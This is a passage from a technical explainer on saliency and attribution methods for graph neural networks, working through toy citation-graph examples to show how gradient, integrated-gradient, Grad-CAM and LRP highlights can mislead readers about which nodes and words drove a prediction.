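# Saliency explanations of graph neural networks, and why highlighted nodes and words can mislead readers

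## What is a graph neural network, and what does a highlighted explanation of it show?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that makes predictions from a set of items and the links between them. For each item, it computes a list of numbers, called a representation, from the item's own data and the data of the items linked to it. Researchers have trained GNNs to sort scientific papers by subject, flag rumours on social media, predict how well a compound dissolves in water, and distinguish subtypes of breast cancer in tissue images.

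A trained GNN outputs a prediction without explaining it. Since 2019, researchers have tried to explain individual predictions afterwards by giving each part of the input a score, called an attribution, for how much it mattered. They usually show attributions as colour, with the important parts in dark shades, and an explanation in this form is called a saliency explanation. Sometimes the model did not rely on the dark parts, although readers naturally conclude that it did.

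### Nodes, edges and messages

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between them. *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of molecules, where atoms are nodes and bonds are edges, and citation networks, where papers are nodes and citations are edges. Each node also has features, which are numbers that describe it. Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed are three citation datasets used as standard tests. In *Progressive Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Node Classification* (2020), as in much other work on these datasets, a paper's features are a long row of ones and zeros recording which words occur in its abstract, and the model has to predict the paper's subject.

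A GNN mixes the features of linked nodes by message passing. In one round, every node collects the current vectors of its neighbours and combines them into a single vector, usually by adding or averaging. A learned function then takes this vector together with the node's own and produces the node's new vector. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) put the step into a general form that covers at least eight earlier models. Without the terms for data on the edges, it reads:

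$$h_v^{(k+1)} = U\Big(h_v^{(k)},\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} M\big(h_v^{(k)}, h_u^{(k)}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $k$ rounds, starting from its features at $k=0$, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. The function $M$ turns a neighbour's vector into a message, and $U$ combines the sum of the messages with $v$'s current vector. Training sets the parameters of both functions. Much of the difference between architectures is in how they compute and combine the messages. According to *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023), a graph convolutional network passes the neighbours' vectors on unchanged and averages them, whereas a graph attention network learns the messages with an attention mechanism, which lets some neighbours count for more than others.

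Each round extends a node's reach by one link. After three rounds, as Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues point out, a node has information about nodes three links away. A prediction about a paper can therefore depend on papers it never cites, so an explanation has to cover that wider neighbourhood.

In node classification, the model labels individual nodes. For the citation collections, it is usually trained on the correct subjects of 20 papers per class and then predicts the subjects of the others. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016), which introduced the graph convolutional network, reported 81.5 percent accuracy on Cora, against 75.7 percent for the best earlier method in its comparison. In graph classification, the model gives one label to a whole graph. After the last round, a readout step merges all the node vectors, for instance by averaging them,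 and a classifier predicts the label from the result. In rumour detection, for example, the posts in a thread can be the nodes and the replies the edges, and the model predicts whether the post that started the thread is a rumour.

### Text on the nodes

A graph whose nodes contain text is called a text-attributed graph. Typical nodes are papers with abstracts or products with descriptions. The survey *Large Language Models Meet Text-Attributed Graphs* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also applies the term to graphs with text on the edges or on the graph as a whole.

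A row of ones and zeros is a crude summary of an abstract, and most current systems use a language model instead. Acting as a text encoder, the language model takes each node's text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns it into one vector, which becomes the node's features. The GNN then combines the vectors by message passing. *DuConTE* (2026) describes this pipeline as the more common of the two main designs. In the other, a single language model handles text and graph structure together. *GraphNarrator* (Pan, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain a typical pipeline model, which feeds the output of BERT, a widely used text encoder, into a GNN with two rounds of message passing.

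Developers can train the encoder and the GNN together, or train the encoder first, freeze its vectors and then train the GNN on them; *TaLK* (2026) describes both procedures. Either way, the GNN receives only a vector that blends all the words of a node, so a method that scores words has to work back through the encoder. In most of these hybrid models, the encoder has little or no access to the graph, according to *DuConTE*. A paper therefore enters the GNN with the same vector whichever paper cites it.

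### A citation graph with four papers

Suppose paper T cites papers P, Q and R, and the model has to classify T as either reinforcement learning, where programs learn from trial and reward, or genetic algorithms, where solutions evolve by selection. Suppose also that the text encoder turns each text into just two numbers. The first is high for texts that resemble reinforcement learning, and the second is high for texts that resemble genetic algorithms.

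| Node | Text | Vector | Effect on the lead of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | A robot that learns to walk by trial and error | (0.4, 0.3) | +0.10 |
| P | Reward signals for learning agents | (0.9, 0.0) | +0.30 |
| Q | Planning long tasks as a chain of subtasks | (0.5, 0.1) | +0.13 |
| R | Evolving robot gaits with genetic algorithms | (0.1, 0.8) | −0.23 |

Suppose the GNN runs one round of the simplest kind, in which T adds the average of its neighbours' vectors to its own. The average of P, Q and R is (0.5, 0.3), so T ends up with (0.9, 0.6). The first number leads by 0.3, so the model predicts reinforcement learning. The last column of the table shows how much each of the four papers contributes to that lead. P, for instance, adds a third of 0.9, or 0.3, to the first number and nothing to the second.

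The final vector alone doesn't show this division, because three citations with the vector (0.5, 0.3) each would have produced the same result. In a model that only averages and adds, anyone who knows the inputs can calculate the contributions by hand. Real GNNs apply non-linear functions between rounds, so the effect of one paper can depend on what the others contain, and there is no longer one obvious way to split the lead into parts. Different attribution methods split it in different ways.

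### What the highlighted display looks like

A display for this example would draw the four papers as boxes, with lines from T to the other three. The box for P would be dark red, those for Q and T a paler red, and R might be blue because it counted against the prediction. The words inside each box would also be shaded. For example, "reward" might be dark in P and "trial and error" somewhat lighter in T.

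Pan and colleagues print a real example for a Cora paper about hierarchical control, which their model assigned to reinforcement learning. It shows thirteen papers up to two links apart, with individual words shaded from light to dark red. They also explain predictions on a network of books that customers buy together. In *Contrastive Token-level Explanations for Graph-based Rumour Detection*, Chin and Lee (2025) shade each post in a thread by its importance. Words inside the post are marked blue if they favour the predicted class in particular, green if they matter to the task in general, and red if they count against the prediction.

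The nodes do not have to contain text. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, coloured the atoms of a sucrose molecule red if they raised its predicted solubility and blue if they lowered it. Jaume, Pati and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology*, turned images of breast tissue into graphs with cell nuclei as nodes, each linked to at most five close neighbours. The GNN predicted the cancer subtype, and the display highlighted the nuclei that had driven the prediction, so pathologists could look at cells instead of the blurry patches of pixels that earlier methods had given them.

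Colours have no standard meaning across displays. Red marks evidence for the prediction in the sucrose picture and evidence against it in the rumour display. Some displays use only one colour, which shows the size of an effect but not its direction. In the example above, such a display would make R darker than Q, and a reader could easily mistake the paper on genetic algorithms for a reason behind the answer "reinforcement learning".

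The methods behind these pictures came from image classifiers. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computed saliency maps, which highlight the areas of a photograph that matter most for a given class. In 2019, Baldassarre and Azizpour adapted this and related techniques to graphs, as did Pope and colleagues. According to the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), Pope's group built graph versions of three methods for image networks. The adapted methods treat nodes like pixels and their features like colour channels. Chin and Lee object that this loses the nuance of the text in a node.

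Baldassarre and Azizpour note that an image-style method cannot score edges that carry no data of their own, even though the existence of a link is itself information. Highlighted graphs are also harder to check than highlighted photographs. Most people can tell whether the highlighted area of a photograph covers the dog, but judging graphs of molecules or citations often takes specialist knowledge, as Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) observe in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: A Taxonomic Survey*.

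### Faithful, plausible, stable, understood

Looking sensible is weak evidence that a highlight is correct. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that researchers had often confused: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either one without the other, because people judge it against their own knowledge of the subject, and the model may have reached its answer in a different way.

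Suppose that a display of the four papers shades "trial and error" in T darkest and leaves P nearly white. This looks plausible, since trial and error is central to reinforcement learning, but it is badly unfaithful to the model. T's own text supplied only 0.10 of the lead. With that text blank, the scores would be (0.5, 0.3) and the answer would be the same. If T had not cited P, the scores would have been (0.7, 0.75) and the answer would have been genetic algorithms. A faithful display can also look implausible. If a model relies on an irrelevant word, a faithful display will shade that word, which is useful because it exposes the model's mistake.

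*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits with random labels, so that it could do no better than guess. Many saliency methods still produced sensible-looking maps for a zero, much like those from a properly trained network, even though this network had learned nothing about zeros that a map could show. Only two of the methods they examined fully passed their checks. For a few methods, numerical measures did detect a difference that was not visible, and later work attributed part of the effect to particular combinations of network, method and task. The experiment is still a strong reason not to judge an attribution method by how its output looks.

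The confusion matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, because nothing about it would make the judge suspicious.

An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look good, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misrepresents how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of explanations measures plausibility and should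 not be used to test faithfulness. That seems right for a model whose workings nobody knows. For the four-paper model, however, people can compare an explanation with the arithmetic, and researchers can build other test cases in which they know the rule in advance. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it unhelpful to call methods simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation simplifies the model and will fail on some inputs, so they ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

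Stability is a separate test of an explanation method. If T gains a citation unrelated to its subject and the prediction stays the same, the shading of P, Q and R should barely change. A large change would count against the method, under a common assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg spell out, that similar inputs with similar outputs should receive similar explanations. A small change is only weak evidence for the method, because a program that always shaded the first paper in the reference list would also be very stable, even though its output would have no connection with the model.

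Even faithful and stable scores can mislead readers. Someone who sees "robot" shaded dark inside R might think that the word counted for reinforcement learning, or against it, or that the model would have changed its answer without it. The reader can't tell from the colour alone which of these is right, and each leads to different expectations about what the model will do with the next paper.

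## How do gradient and attribution methods score nodes and their features?

An attribution method starts from the score $y$ that the model gives to the class it predicted and works back to the input, giving each feature of each node its own score. A display can rarely show hundreds of scores per node, so a last step merges each node's scores into one number, which sets the node's colour. Most attribution methods for graphs use the gradient, which measures how fast $y$ rises or falls when one input number changes slightly and all the others stay fixed.

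A classifier usually ends with a softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities. Xie and Lu (2019) point out in *Interpreting and Understanding Graph Convolutional Neural Network using Gradient-based Attribution Method* that the softmax can weaken the gradients, and that researchers therefore usually take the score from just before it. If a two-class model is 99 percent certain, the softmax multiplies the gradients by 0.99 × 0.01, or about a hundredth. Below, $y$ is the score before the softmax.

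### The first versions for graphs

Baldassarre and Azizpour presented their work at a 2019 workshop and described it as the first, to their knowledge, to focus on explanation techniques for graph networks. The experimental survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* repeats the claim, but other groups were slightly earlier. *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2018) had already used graph networks to locate the groups of atoms behind a molecule's properties, and Xie and Lu's paper came out in March 2019.

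Baldassarre and Azizpour adapted the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to graph neural networks. In *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Pope, Kolouri and colleagues adapted gradient maps, class activation mapping (CAM), its variant Grad-CAM, and excitation backpropagation, which passes importance back through the layers as probabilities. Xie and Lu multiplied the gradients by the inputs. In *Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers* (2025), Anakok, Barbillon and colleagues credit a later group, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues, with the graph version of integrated gradients.

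### Plain gradient

Write $x_j$ for the feature vector of node $j$. The plain gradient for this node is a vector with one entry per feature:

$$g_j = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j}$$

A large entry in the gradient means a slight change in the feature would change the score a lot. Software can compute all the entries in one backward pass through the network, using backpropagation, which is also used to train it.

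The gradient measures how sensitive a prediction is to each feature, not how much each feature contributed to it. Baldassarre and Azizpour trained a network on a toy problem in which sick people infect the healthy people they meet. When they used the plain gradient to explain why a healthy person had become infected, that same person got a high score, because being sicker at the start would also make them sicker at the end. The score describes the network correctly, but most readers would want to know who passed on the disease.

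On graphs, the plain gradient has a further weakness, and a GNN without any non-linear functions shows it exactly. Let $A$ be the propagation matrix, whose entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight with which the vector of node $j$ enters the new vector of node $i$ in one round. A layer of a graph convolutional network, as Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, write it, multiplies the node features by such a matrix and by a matrix of learned weights, and then applies a non-linear function. Without that function, $L$ layers multiply the features by $A$ a total of $L$ times, and the learned weights of all the layers collapse into a single vector $w$ for each class. The score of node $i$ is then

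$$y_i = \sum_j (A^L)_{ij}\; w \cdot x_j$$

and its gradient with respect to the features of node $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = (A^L)_{ij}\, w$$

The gradient does not depend on the features $x_j$. All nodes share the same $w$, so their gradients differ only through $(A^L)_{ij}$, which depends on where the node sits in the graph. Plain gradient therefore ranks nodes by position, regardless of their features.

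In a simpler version of the example with papers T, P, Q and R, T has the features (1, 1), P has (1, 0), Q has (0, 1) and R has (0, 0). The model runs one round, in which it averages T's vector with those of the three papers T cites, and the weight vector is $w = (2, -1)$. Each paper has weight ¼ in the average, so each has the gradient (0.5, −0.25), and all four would get the same shade. Swapping the texts of P and R would not change the display.

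With more rounds, the entry $(A^L)_{ij}$ sums over all paths of $L$ steps between the two nodes, where a step may also stay in place. Xie and Lu write the gradient of a general network as a sum over paths in the same way. Suppose that every node averages itself with its neighbours for two rounds, and that P and Q are both linked to another paper S, while R is linked to a paper U. The weights are then 0.31 for T, 0.15 each for P, Q and R, 0.17 for S and 0.08 for U. S ranks above P, although T does not cite S, because two paths lead to S. Xie and Lu warn against following only the path that stays at the central node. In this example, that would miss four fifths of T's own weight, which comes from paths that go out to a neighbour and back.

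In real GNNs, the non-linear function between rounds is most often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A path through a zeroed number adds nothing to the gradient, so the content of the papers has some influence on the gradient by switching paths on and off. In graph attention networks, the content also affects the weights in $A$. Some architectures, such as GraphSAGE, use separate learned weights for a node's own vector and for its neighbours, so $w$ can differ between positions, though still not between texts. The derivation is exact only for the linear case, but many GNNs for citation graphs are fairly close to linear, with two layers and one ReLU between them.

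From the same formula, we would expect the maps for different classes to look similar, because changing the class replaces $w$ but leaves $(A^L)_{ij}$ the same. Pope and colleagues found this when they measured contrastivity, the share of highlighted nodes that differ between the maps for two classes, on two collections of photographs turned into graphs of objects and three collections of molecules. The gradient maps scored between 0.02 and 0.77 out of 100. They concluded that the method is unsuitable for explaining why a model chose one class over another.

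### Input times gradient

A simple remedy is to multiply each entry of the gradient by the feature itself. For feature $f$ of node $j$, the score is

$$s_{jf} = x_{jf}\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{jf}}$$

Xie and Lu justify this with the linear case, where weight times input is exactly what a feature adds to the output. For a non-linear network, they treat the gradient as the weights of the best linear approximation around the input.

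In the four-paper model, T now gets 0.25, P gets 0.5, Q gets −0.25 and R gets 0. The scores add up to the model's output, 0.5. P is the strongest evidence for the class and Q counts against it, so the method recovers the content that the plain gradient lost.

However, a feature with the value zero always gets the score zero, whatever the model does with it. When features mark words as present (1) or absent (0), an absent word therefore scores zero even if the model relies on its absence. The sign can also mislead. If a feature has the value −3 and the gradient −2, the score is their product, +6, although raising the value would lower the output. This is common with vectors from text encoders, which contain many negative numbers.

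Anakok and colleagues found a similar problem in simulated networks of plants and pollinators, where feature values were spread evenly around zero. In their simplest setting, a smoothed gradient gave the right sign for every feature that made links rarer, while input times gradient gave the right sign for only about 1 percent of these features. They had averaged each feature's scores over all the nodes. Multiplying the gradient by a negative input flips its sign, so averaging the products over positive and negative inputs can easily lose the direction of the effect. However, input times gradient was better at separating real features from noise.

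### From feature scores to one node score

All these methods produce a vector of scores for each node, which researchers reduce to a single number in different ways. Baldassarre and Azizpour sum the squared entries of the gradient (its squared norm). Pope and colleagues first set the negative entries to zero, to keep only the features that support the class, and then take the norm. Llorente, Fawzy and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, average the absolute values. They note that the original method, designed for photographs, used the largest value among the three colour channels, whereas a node can have a great many features. Another option is a signed sum, as in the last example.

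The choice can change the order of the nodes. The table applies three of these rules to input times gradient in the four-paper model.

| Paper | Scores of the two features | Signed sum | Mean of absolute values | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | (0.5, −0.25) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| P | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Q | (0, −0.25) | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| R | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

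P ranks first by the signed sum, and T ranks first by the other two rules. T's two features have scores of opposite sign, which cancel in the signed sum but both count under the other rules. Each ranking is defensible, since the signed sum measures a paper's net effect on the output, while the mean of absolute values measures the average size of its features' effects, regardless of sign. If a caption mentions only "importance", readers can't tell which one the colours show.

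The squared norm and the mean of absolute values can also rank nodes differently. A node with the feature scores (3, 0, 0, 0) has a squared norm of 9 and a mean of 0.75, while a node with (1, −1, 1, −1) has 4 and 1, so the second node ranks higher only by the mean. Llorente and colleagues avoid the norm because a few large entries can dominate it, but they did not compare the rules and say that choosing the best one would take a thorough study. In a linear GNN, switching rules does not improve the plain gradient, because every node's gradient is a multiple of the same vector $w$ and both rules therefore rank the nodes in the same order.

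Baldassarre and Azizpour prefer not to merge the scores when each feature has its own meaning. A pixel's red, green and blue values mean little separately, but an atom's type and its number of hydrogens are different facts about it. Their detailed displays show each feature separately and keep the sign of the gradient. This works for an atom with a handful of properties, but not for the output of a text encoder, where a single coordinate has no meaning that a reader could use.

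### Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. At every ReLU, the ordinary gradient passes through if the forward signal was positive. Guided backpropagation adds the condition that the gradient itself must be positive:

$$g_{\text{in}} = \mathbf{1}[z > 0]\;\max(0,\, g_{\text{out}})$$

Here $z$ is the ReLU's input in the forward pass, $g_{\text{out}}$ is the gradient arriving from the output side, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Guided backpropagation is meant to keep only the signals that excite the predicted class, which gives cleaner pictures, but it misses evidence that works by suppressing something. In the infection problem, an immune person stays healthy among sick neighbours. Plain gradient and LRP both marked the immunity as important, but guided backpropagation left it out because its gradient was negative.

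SmoothGrad deals with a different complaint, that gradient maps look noisy. It adds small random amounts to the input many times and averages the gradients:

$$\hat g_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j}\bigg|_{X + E^{(k)}}$$

$X$ stands for all the node features, and each $E^{(k)}$ is a new sample of random noise. The user must choose the noise strength; Anakok and colleagues set the standard deviation to a tenth of each feature's range. With word features, the noisy inputs describe papers that could not exist, such as one that contains a word 0.93 times. Because the noise doesn't change the links, SmoothGrad averages only over changes in the papers' text, not in their citations.

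In a linear GNN, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation give the same result as the plain gradient, because the gradient is the same everywhere and there is no ReLU to clip at. Trained GNNs seem to behave similarly. Llorente and colleagues compared plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and a related method on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, and the four scored almost alike, whereas they differ widely on image networks. They suggest that such differences build up over many layers and that GNNs are too shallow for this to happen. The linear result is consistent with this explanation. It also implies that agreement among the four methods is not evidence that they are right, because all of them could be ranking nodes by position.

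### When either of two nodes is enough

Suppose a model gives a paper the score

$$y = \min(1,\; x_P + x_Q)$$

where $x_P$ and $x_Q$ are 1 if P and Q mention reinforcement learning and 0 if they do not. Either mention is enough for the full score. When both inputs are 1, the sum is 2, well above the cap, and a slight change in either input has no effect. The plain gradient is 0 for both papers, and so is input times gradient. Yet the score comes entirely from these two papers, as it would be 0 without them. Taking away one paper at a time does not reveal this either, because the other still supplies the full score.

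This problem is usually called saturation, and the taxonomic survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* lists it among the main limits of the plain gradient. SmoothGrad helps only if the noise is strong enough to push the sum below the cap. With a standard deviation of 0.1 per input, that would take a fluctuation of about seven standard deviations, which never happens in practice. With 0.5, the sum would fall below the cap in about 8 percent of the samples, and both papers would score about 0.08.

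Integrated gradients was designed for such cases. The method chooses a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "nothing there", and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averaging the gradient along the way:

$$s_{jf} = (x_{jf} - x'_{jf}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{jf}}\bigg|_{x' + \alpha (x - x')} d\alpha$$

From a baseline of zero, the two inputs grow together. Both gradients are 1 over the first half of the line, where the inputs sum to less than 1, and 0 over the second half, so each paper scores 0.5. Integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline, which here is 1 − 0. In practice, a program approximates the integral by computing the gradient at points along the line, so the method needs many backward passes instead of one.

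Two scores of 0.5 divide the credit fairly, but they do not show that either paper alone would have been enough. A model that adds 0.5 for each paper would produce the same scores, but its output would halve if P were removed. A reader cannot use the colours to distinguish between the two models.

Explanations can also miss a relevant node when a GNN takes the maximum over the neighbours instead of a sum or an average. Baldassarre and Azizpour give the example of a healthy person with two sick contacts, either of whom could have passed on the infection. The gradient of a maximum flows only to the largest input, and all three of their methods marked only one contact. When the network summed over the neighbours, the explanations included both.

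In trained models too, a neighbour with a zero gradient can still affect the prediction. Llorente and colleagues tested GNNs without self-loops, the links from each node to itself that include its own features in the average. For a graph convolutional network on Cora, they deleted every neighbour that the plain gradient had scored above zero, and 61 percent of the papers kept their original label. When they deleted all neighbours, only 17 percent did. Many predictions therefore depended on neighbours with a score of exactly zero. For graph attention networks on Cora, the figures were much closer, at 22 and 19 percent. Llorente and colleagues advise against gradient-based methods for models without self-loops.

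### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients need a baseline, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one to use. Anakok and colleagues call it arbitrary in their definition. The common choice is zero. For word features, zero represents an abstract with no words, but for vectors from a text encoder, it may not correspond to any text, even an empty one.

The choice of baseline changes the scores. In the four-paper model with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients match input times gradient, giving 0.25, 0.5, −0.25 and 0 for T, P, Q and R. If the baseline for all four is instead the average paper, with features (0.5, 0.5), the scores become 0.125, 0.375, −0.375 and −0.125. Q now counts against the class as strongly as P counts for it, and R changes from neutral to negative because it is less favourable to the class than a typical paper. Both sets of scores are correct, but the first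 compares each paper with a blank one and the second with a typical one. In the saturated model, a baseline in which Q is already present gives both papers a score of 0, since the total is at the cap along the whole line from baseline to input.

A node with blank features is also different from a missing node. R scores 0 from the zero baseline because its features are already zero, but it still makes up a quarter of the average. If T did not cite R, the average would run over three papers and the output would rise from 0.5 to 0.67. A baseline for the features cannot capture this effect, because the links stay in place while the features fade in. The white box for R therefore does not mean that the citation made no difference.

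### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM leaves the input aside and works with the vectors that the nodes have after the message passing. Let $F_{nk}$ be entry $k$ of the final vector of node $n$, in a graph of $N$ nodes. The method first computes how much the class score depends on entry $k$, on average over all the nodes, and then uses the result to weight the node's own entries:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \frac{\partial y}{\partial F_{nk}}, \qquad s_n = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k F_{nk}\Big)$$

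This gives one score per node. The older method, CAM, reads the weights off the last layer, so it requires a model that averages the node vectors and then applies a single layer of weights. For such models, the two methods produce the same map. The reason for using the final vectors came from image networks, where later layers tend to respond to meaningful things such as faces, and early layers to edges.

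In a GNN, however, a node's final vector mixes its own features with those of its surroundings. Suppose the small model labels the whole graph of four papers instead of T alone. Every paper averages itself with its neighbours once, and the model then averages the four results and applies $w$. Grad-CAM gives 0.125 to T, 0.375 to P, 0 to Q and 0.125 to R. R scores as much as T, although its own features are all zero, because averaging has mixed T's features into its vector. Input times gradient gives 0.44, 0.375, −0.19 and 0 in the same order, and ranks T first because T's features reach all four papers. A dark node in a Grad-CAM display may therefore have received its evidence from its neighbours, and the problem grows with every round of averaging. The taxonomic survey notes that Grad-CAM assumes that final vectors reflect the importance of the inputs, which may not be true, and that neither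 CAM nor Grad-CAM can explain node classification in this form.

Pope and colleagues nevertheless found Grad-CAM the most suitable of their methods for graphs of moderate size, largely because its maps for two classes hardly overlapped. Its contrastivity was between 99.99 and 100 on all five collections. This is probably due in part to the set-up. With only two classes, training pushes the two sets of weights in opposite directions, and since each map keeps only positive values, a node that appears in one tends to be missing from the other. Llorente and colleagues also question the measure, because two classes may share patterns, in which case their explanations should overlap. A Grad-CAM variant that averages the maps from all the layers had a contrastivity of only 29 to 60. Jaume and colleagues averaged maps this way for their tissue graphs to get smoother scores for the nuclei.

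### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP treats the output as a quantity, called relevance, and hands it back layer by layer until it reaches the input. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. If neuron $i$ has the value $x_i$ and sends $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + b_j + \epsilon}\; R_j$$

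The term $b_j$ is the neuron's bias, a learned constant, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. For a GNN, Jaume and colleagues treat the step in which a node collects its neighbours' vectors as another layer of weights, so relevance passes back along the links. The same procedure can continue through a text encoder to individual words.

Baldassarre and Azizpour tried three methods on the infection problem, and LRP gave the most natural explanation. The sick contact and the meeting counted for the infection, and the person's initial good health counted against it. They attribute this to LRP dividing up the actual output, while gradients describe what would happen if the input changed.

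Without biases, the relevance at every layer would add up to the output. Baldassarre and Azizpour point out that their networks do have biases, which absorb some of the relevance, and readers can't use a score for an internal constant. For example, a network can compute the saturated model, $\min(1, x_P + x_Q)$, as 1 minus the ReLU of $1 - x_P - x_Q$. When both inputs are 1, the ReLU outputs zero and the constant 1 supplies the whole score, so the rule above assigns all the relevance to the constant and none to the two papers.

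LRP is also a family of rules, which can give different scores. In the four-paper model, the basic rule reproduces input times gradient, with 0.25 for T and 0.5 for P. Baldassarre and Azizpour print a version that counts only positive contributions. In the same model, it gives T and P 0.25 each and Q zero, so P no longer scores higher than T and the scores no longer show the evidence against the class. They had also tried a rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately, but found it unstable when many inputs or weights were zero, as is common with features that encode categories. Because a zero input cannot receive any relevance, they encoded "healthy" and "sick" as −1 and +1 in the infection problem. Someone who plans to use LRP may therefore have to consider it before training the model.

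### Learning a mask instead

Mask-learning explainers search for a small part of the graph that is enough to preserve the prediction. The best-known one, GNNExplainer, gives each edge or feature a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the input by these numbers and runs the GNN on the result. It adjusts the numbers step by step to keep the prediction close to the original and the mask small. PGExplainer trains a separate network to produce such masks for edges. The final numbers look just like attributions when displayed as scores, but they describe what would be enough to preserve the prediction, whereas input times gradient and LRP divide up the output. In the saturated model, P alone is enough, and so is Q alone, or half of each. These masks all have the same total size, so the search doesn't favour any of them, and the display may highlight only one of two papers that had the same effect.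 Mask values between 0 and 1 can also add meaning that the original graph did not have, which the taxonomic survey calls the "introduced evidence" problem. GNNExplainer finds its masks by following gradients, so it can also fail in the ways they do. In the test without self-loops, it missed the important neighbours on Cora as badly as the plain gradient did.

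## How does a node's score reach the words inside it?

Many displays shade single words, but a GNN takes only numbers as input. The way those numbers were computed from the text determines whether an attribution can be traced back to a word.

### When each feature is a word

In the citation datasets whose features record which words occur in an abstract, each feature's score is already a word's score. Words that do not occur in the abstract cause the problem.

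*What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) works this case out for a linear classifier that sorts newsgroup posts by topic without using a graph. The classifier multiplies the value $x_f$ of each of 70,631 words by a weight $w_f$, sums the products and adds a constant $b$. The squared gradient gives each word the score $w_f^2$ in every post, and nearly all of the total score goes to words that a given post does not contain. LRP gives $w_f x_f + b/D$ to each of the $D$ distinct words in the post.

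The same happens in a linear GNN, where all papers share one list of word weights, apart from a scaling that depends on position. Suppose the weight is 2 for "reward" and −3 for "chromosome", and paper P contains only "reward". Ignoring the scaling, the plain gradient gives "chromosome" the score with the larger magnitude, while input times gradient gives 2 to "reward" and 0 to "chromosome".

A program that shades text can't show the score of an absent word, and multiplying a present word's score by one doesn't change it. So when features are zero or one, the two methods colour the words of the abstract identically, but they still colour the node differently. The squared norm of P's gradient is 4 + 9 = 13, and 9 of that comes from a word that the reader can't see because it isn't in the abstract.

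"Chromosome" scores zero because the paper is compared with a blank abstract, which also lacks the word. If the baseline is instead the average paper, and a third of all papers contain "chromosome", the score is (0 − ⅓) × (−3) = +1, in favour of reinforcement learning. A display would have to list absent words separately to show this.

Word features also ignore context, so a word gets one score per text, however often it occurs. Arras and colleagues found that their linear classifier gave high relevance to "the", "is" and "of", to "she" as a sign of medicine, and to the name "henry" as a sign of space research. About 79 percent of the occurrences of "henry" in the training posts were in the space group. They count these highlights against the linear model and prefer those of a neural network with almost the same accuracy. However, weight times input is exact for a linear model, so the highlight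 on "henry" is faithful to the model even though it looks implausible.

### When the GNN receives one vector per text

When a text encoder produces a node's features, individual features no longer correspond to words. *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025) defines the input of such a GNN as $x_v = f_e(T(v))$, where $T(v)$ is the text of node $v$ and $f_e$ is the encoder. An attribution method that traces the GNN's output back to its input assigns scores to the entries of $x_v$ (768 in the standard version of BERT). If a dataset supplies these vectors without the encoder, a display can only merge the scores and colour the whole node.

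A program with access to a frozen encoder can still pass gradients or relevance back through it, because freezing only stops training from changing the encoder's weights.

If the encoder is available but its inner workings are not, a program can delete one word, encode the text again, rerun the GNN and record how far the class score falls. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) describes this method, called leave-one-out, for text classifiers without a graph. A text of $M$ words takes $M+1$ runs. At 100 words per paper, a display of thirteen papers like the one from Pan and colleagues would need 1,301 runs of the GNN. As Delaunay notes, the method also fails when either of two words would have been enough for the prediction, as it does for nodes. The user must choose between removing the word, which shifts the rest of the text, and replacing it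 with a placeholder, which keeps the positions but may be a symbol the model has never seen.

### CT-LRP: from the thread to the post to the token

Chin and Lee designed Contrastive Token Layerwise Relevance Propagation (CT-LRP) for their rumour displays. It joins the encoder to the GNN and works backwards in three steps.

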